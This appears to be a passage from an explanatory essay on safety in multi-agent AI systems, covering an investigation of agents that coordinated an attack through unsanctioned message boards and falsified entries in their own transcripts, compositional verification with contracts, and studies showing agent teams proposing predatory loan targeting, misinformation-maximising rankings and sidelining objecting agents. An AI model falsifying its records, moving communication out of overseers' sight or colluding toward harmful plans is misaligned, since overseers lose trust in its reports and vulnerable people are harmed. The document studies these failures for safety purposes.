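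Only after examining the larger set, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts, which they found in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them. In a check against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours, which could make a cause appear to come after its effect.

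Nobody could read all this material in six days because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. These agents missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had been deceptive. The human investigators checked samples but had to rely on the analysis agents for much of the rest.

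Some questions remained open. The investigators don't know why many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time on 12 July. A small part of the communication took place elsewhere. OpenAI had already seen agents use unsanctioned message boards during training in May, but the investigation did not cover those incidents.

The definition of a decisive error does not work here. If someone had stopped the agent that set up the main message board, the others might well have gathered on another board that had already existed for about five hours. If other agents would have done the same work, no single agent's action was decisive, even though the agents together caused the attack. The more useful causes to identify are in the setup, which combined impossible tasks, long running times and an isolation measure that did not work.

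Those causes don't explain why the agents were disposed to behave this way. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators had no mandate to examine this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour stems from particular training runs and whether the planned remedies address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

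### One long transcript or many short ones

Steps take less work to check closely when they are split among short transcripts. If a reviewer rereads the transcript from the start before judging each new step, a transcript of 100 steps requires 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 readings of a step, while ten transcripts of 10 steps require only 550 in total. The split saves no reading for a reviewer who reads everything just once, but a person can still finish a short transcript without forgetting how it began.

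Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as logs grew from fewer than 20 steps to more than 90, and on the longest logs all three methods almost never named the right step. Some of this decline is unavoidable because a longer log has more wrong steps to choose from. When GPT-4o went through the logs one step at a time, it named the right step 20.4% of the time on the automatically generated systems, whose logs had at most 10 steps, and 7.9% of the time on the longer logs of the hand-built system. Random guesses would have scored 19.1% and 4.2%, so the model did little better than chance even on the shorter logs.

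Many short transcripts also create work that a single long one, with its steps already in order, does not. The fault may be in a different transcript from the failure, and the inspector has to connect the two. Among 1,200 agents, 719,400 pairs might have influenced each other. METR avoided searching all of them only because most of the communication went through the message board.

Failures are easiest to trace in a system such as MAKER, which records everything each call receives. Splitting the loan decision among agents would help in the same way only if the system recorded each agent's complete input, including the version of every file it opened.

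A missing record is also harder to notice when there are many transcripts. Removing 50 steps from the middle of a single transcript will probably leave text that doesn't fit together, but if 50 transcripts out of 1,300 are missing, the rest may still make sense. The inspector can find such a gap as METR did, by picking messages at random and checking whether there is a transcript from each message's author.

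## Do well-behaved parts make a well-behaved whole?

An inspector with every transcript may still find that each agent did its job but the system caused harm. Developers would like to rule this out in advance by testing each part, but the safety of the whole also depends on how the parts fit together. Engineers can establish that a whole system will follow some precisely stated rules, but they can't yet do this for most of what people mean by good behaviour.

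### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers use a method called assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component comes with an assumption about the rest of the system and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes this as

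⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

which means that any system that contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For two components, the simplest rule is

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Here "true" stands for no assumption at all, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together.

Suppose the bank must never approve a loan whose monthly repayment exceeds 40% of the applicant's income. The scorer sees only the reader's table, so its developers can prove that it enforces this rule only by assuming that the table never overstates income. The reader's developers then have to show that this assumption holds for any file. Our applicant earns 3,200 dollars, so the highest repayment allowed is 1,280 dollars. If the reader breaks the assumption by adding a partner's wages and entering 4,000 dollars, the scorer may work correctly and still approve a repayment of 1,500 dollars, or 47%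 of the applicant's income.

The method's main attraction is that nobody has to analyse the two components together. The hard part, according to *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012), is finding a small assumption that makes both halves of the argument work. The proof also covers only the property somebody wrote down. For example, a reader that entered everyone's income as zero would satisfy the assumption, and the bank would comply with the 40% rule only because it rejected every loan.

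The simple rule does not allow circular arguments. If the reader and the scorer are each guaranteed to behave well only when the other does, both can misbehave without breaking either guarantee. Engineers can avoid this by showing that both behave well at the start, and that each behaves well at each later step if the other has done so up to then. Neither can then be the first to fail. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular assumptions for groups of learning agents, each of which relies on the others to meet their obligations.

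Nobody can currently prove that a language model will never overstate an income. Developers can instead have an ordinary program check each action before it takes effect. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe such a program for agents that use tools. A contract is an assumption A paired with a guarantee G, and component M satisfies it if

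behaviours of M ⊆ G ∪ Ā

This means that M meets the guarantee whenever the assumption is true. In the refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The program blocks any call that would break the guarantee, so the agent and the program together can satisfy a contract that the agent alone might break. It also distinguishes a broken guarantee from a failed assumption, so an inspector knows whether to look first at the agent or at its surroundings.

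Contracts also make changes easier to assess. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. Developers can look up which guarantees relied on the old policy and recheck only those.

Engineers can therefore ensure that a system of well-behaved parts follows a rule when they can state the rule exactly, every relevant message or action passes through a checked interface, and the separate guarantees together imply the rule. A refund limit meets these conditions, but "do not exploit poor borrowers" does not, because no simple program can decide whether a lending plan is exploitative.

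### Why separate checks may not be enough

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, finds no general framework for verifying multi-agent systems part by part. It considers contracts between language models an open problem because the models' outputs vary from run to run. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that, even in principle, no algorithm can determine for every agent that writes and runs programs whether it will run a dangerous one. Limiting memory and running time makes the problem solvable, but still impractically hard. They add that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe together. These results apply to methods meant to work for any agent, so a bank could still enforce one limit on an agent that can call only three functions.

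Conventional software has similar problems. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites decades of research on components that passed their own tests but clashed when developers combined them. Suppose one loan component rounds incomes down as a precaution, and another treats round numbers as a sign that the applicant was guessing. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they would mark every income as doubtful.

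Subtasks that look harmless can also add up to a harmful task. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone.

### The same model alone and in a team

Where no exact rule exists, researchers have to test whether good behaviour carries over from one agent to a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), using 12 tasks and five models. They gave each task to a single agent and to a team running on the same model, then scored the results for business success and ethics. For written proposals, the ethics score measured how well the result fit Anthropic's constitution, the published principles it trains its Claude models to follow.

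Ten tasks were for a consultancy whose clients each wanted a business plan. The researchers based each request on conduct for which a US federal agency had pursued a real company or individual. In the loan task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. In its data, poorer households and some minority borrowers, who often refinanced or paid late fees, were the most profitable. The lender Countrywide Financial had paid $335 million to settle claims that it had discriminated against minority borrowers.

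The consultancy team had agents acting as managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers asked the single agent to simulate a discussion among members of a consultancy before writing. Seven language models from different companies rated the proposals from 1 to 7.

In the other two tasks, a project manager agent divided a software project among coding agents that approved one another's code. One program had to pick 50 news articles that would attract many views, using data in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the finished programs and measured views, false articles, costs and missed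 cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent led by 2.92 points on the ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals score very well on ethics, but the lead was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals.

In the loan task, for example, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. One team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, offering them loans designed to be refinanced every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the targeting to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

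Model judges might prefer cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out the plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The model judges gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. The raters were online workers, not ethicists. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how closely two raters would have agreed.

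The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so any system that pursues the business goal more effectively tends to lose ethics points. Some of the gap may therefore come from greater effectiveness, which a stronger single agent might also have. But the transcripts suggest that dividing the work also contributed to the gap.

### Lost constraints and ignored objections

When a manager agent split up a task, constraints that it did not write into the subtasks tended to disappear. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that searched the web or made financial projections completed their parts without considering them. Single agents saw the whole problem and reasoned about ethics explicitly. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37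 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

In one news run, the team's documentation said that the system should minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the code that ranked the articles:

priority = 0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

A single agent given the same task used

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation)

Suppose a false story has a misinformation score of 0.8 and an engagement score of 0.9, while a sound story has 0.1 and 0.6. The single agent's formula ranks the sound story higher, at 0.56 to 0.40. If confidence is 0.9 for both, the team's formula ranks the false story higher, at 0.83 to 0.34. False articles made up 88% of the team's top 50 and 20% of the single agent's, although the instructions allowed less than 5%.

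The team's formula would make sense for a list of articles that fact-checkers should read first, so the agents may have misunderstood one another rather than chosen views over truth. A contract between the components could have exposed the mistake. If the ranking code had to guarantee that a higher misinformation score never moves an article up the list, a test with two articles would have failed.

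Some agents objected to harmful plans, but in the consultancy, other agents ignored emails from the objectors and then left them out of later ones. The agent writing the proposal therefore heard mostly from agents that were still cooperating. Agents that saw a problem tended to add caveats or compliance paperwork to a plan instead of rejecting it. In one software run, an agent asked for approval of a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewer approved it even though the reviewer's own algorithm was more balanced. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not check for conflicts with their own work.

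A critic is therefore of little use if other agents can discard its objections. Drexler's open agency model, for example, depends on critics' findings reaching the people who choose a plan.

These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are plausible but not established. Researchers could test the first by writing the ethical constraint into every subtask and seeing whether the gap closes.

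### Where the gap shrinks or disappears

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. They wanted to know whether it was more careful everywhere or specifically behaved better in teams, so they fitted

score = β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × team × newer

plus an adjustment for each consultancy task. "Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The difference between a team and a single agent is β₁ with the older model and β₁ + β₃ with the newer one. The table shows these differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

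| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, and most of the teams' business advantage disappeared. On the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, 0.213, so the gap between them did not change. A small average gap can hide rare bad results. In the consultancy tasks about a car plant and an election, Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

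The evidence from other models is mixed. Shen and colleagues report a similarly large gap for Claude Sonnet 4, but in their detailed results, the ethics gap is clear mainly when they told the agents to ignore ethics. Without that instruction, Sonnet's teams and single agents had similar business scores.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and single agents did at least as well as teams on business. GPT-5-mini's teams often did worse on business because the agents failed to send emails or format them correctly. The Claude constitution is a questionable standard for these models, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's Model Spec. They found differences in only some tasks, including 1.4 points on the loan task, which is weak evidence of a general pattern. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained these models to follow the Model Spec.

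An earlier version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and its abstract claimed that this pattern held in all settings. The revised title replaces "are" with "can be", which fits the evidence better. Good behaviour by a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a team, but a team doesn't always behave worse. Shen and colleagues accept that some team designs might follow the principles better than a single agent.

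### Ninety ways to organise a team

Rearranging the team made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents. The teams were hierarchical, centrally coordinated, flat or randomly connected, and their mix of specialists and generalists varied. Hierarchies and central coordinators slightly lowered both scores, perhaps because they made communication less efficient.

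The agents' instructions mattered more. The researchers told some agents to ignore ethics and varied their share of the team. Teams with a larger share of normally instructed agents scored higher on ethics and lower on business. The teams with the best trade-offs all contained only one kind of agent. No other team beat them on one score without doing worse on the other. When a normal team gained a few agents told to ignore ethics, its ethics score fell without a proportional rise in its business score.

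There is little evidence about remedies. Shen and colleagues state in their introduction that simple review-based measures did not close the gap, but they report no results for these measures, and they leave monitor agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work. The coding agents did have to approve one another's work, but this did not prevent the failures described above. Changing the underlying model is the only remedy with reported success, and it worked in two of the three settings.

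The blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal test in which a team of agents gradually adopted a false account of its situation, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The writer suggests having one agent maintain the shared record. This might help with contradictions such as the one between the news team's documentation and its code, but someone would have to test whether the other agents follow the record.

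### How group size changes a bias

In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 on ethics and teams of two, four or eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85, so most of the drop came between one agent and two. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger groups in a much simpler setting. They use "bias" to mean a preference between two equally useful words, such as "her" and "his", not a conflict with human values.

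In each round of their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. The agents have no instructions to form a group-wide convention, but nearly all groups end up agreeing on one word.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words. Running thousands of agents directly would have been too expensive, so they measured how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory. A round has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five rounds has

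1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible memories. The researchers simulated the groups from these probabilities and found that the results closely matched direct runs of the models.

They compared the choice a single agent made when its memory was empty with the choice groups of 24 settled on. Groups sometimes amplified a bias. Single Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups agreed on "Mexican" even more often. Groups also created biases. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups tended to settle on "African". In other cases, groups reversed a bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

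The effect grew with group size. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically always with 1,000. A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance largely averages out in a large one, where a small tendency in how agents respond to experience can decide it instead.

This also explains how neutral agents can form a biased group. The test of a single agent covers only the empty memory, one of the 1,365 memories. Suppose an agent picks each word half the time at first, but picks "African" 55% of the time after one successful round with each word. The test would find no bias, but the agents' later preference would steadily push the group toward "African".

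For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j), summed over all memories i and j

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the second counts those that enter it. The equation correctly predicted what large groups would do. The group's behaviour therefore followed from its members' behaviour, but only when the researchers used each member's responses to every possible memory. Nobody can list every possible memory of an agent that reads documents and browses the web.

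Test results from one group size or one model may not carry over to others. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". With "her" and "his", single agents had nearly the same leanings in all four models, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

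The game is very different from office work. The agents had no real task, any agent could meet any other, and no group mixed different models. When the agents also exchanged short explanations, bias still appeared and grew with group size, but the researchers did not fully test whether reversals did too. A bank that tries out 10 agents and then deploys 1,000 should repeat its bias tests with 1,000.

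### Who is responsible when no part is at fault?

In the news run, one agent described the goal correctly and another wrote code that did the opposite. If the second agent's instructions didn't explain what the ranking was for, it may have done everything they required. An investigator might then be unable to attribute the decisive error to any one agent.

Shen and colleagues compare such cases to diffusion of responsibility, the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to act when others could act instead. They suggest that a reviewer can make this worse, because each agent may leave ethical problems to another and check its own work less carefully than a single agent would.

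Assume-guarantee reasoning offers a way to assign responsibility. If a component breaks its guarantee, its developer bears some responsibility. If an assumption fails, whoever was supposed to make it true is responsible. A system can also do harm even when every component meets its contract. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) notes that checking parts separately works only if their specifications together imply the specification for the whole. When they don't, the design is at fault, and the people who approved it are responsible.

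In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, a language model acting as the manager agent did part of this design work by writing the subtasks while the system was running. A model can't pay compensation or answer to a court, so responsibility should usually fall on the company that let the model divide the work and used the result. That company can test the whole system, profits from it, and can switch it off. Countrywide likewise paid its settlement as a company.

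The company could object that it bought the model and the orchestration software from different firms and could not have foreseen how they would interact. This excuse is weak if the company never tested them together. It is stronger if the model's developer knew that teams of its agents behaved worse than single agents and did not tell customers. In that case, the developer should share the responsibility, because it had information that its customers could not easily get.

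The hardest case is an open network whose agents belong to many owners, since nobody designed or approved the whole. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, someone harmed by the network would get nothing from the agents' deposits if every agent had followed the rules. Insurance paid for by all the owners could compensate the victim. But each owner would bear only a small share of the cost, so none would have much reason to fix the problem. A regulator could instead require every such market to have an operator that must investigate harm, change the rules and pay if it fails to.
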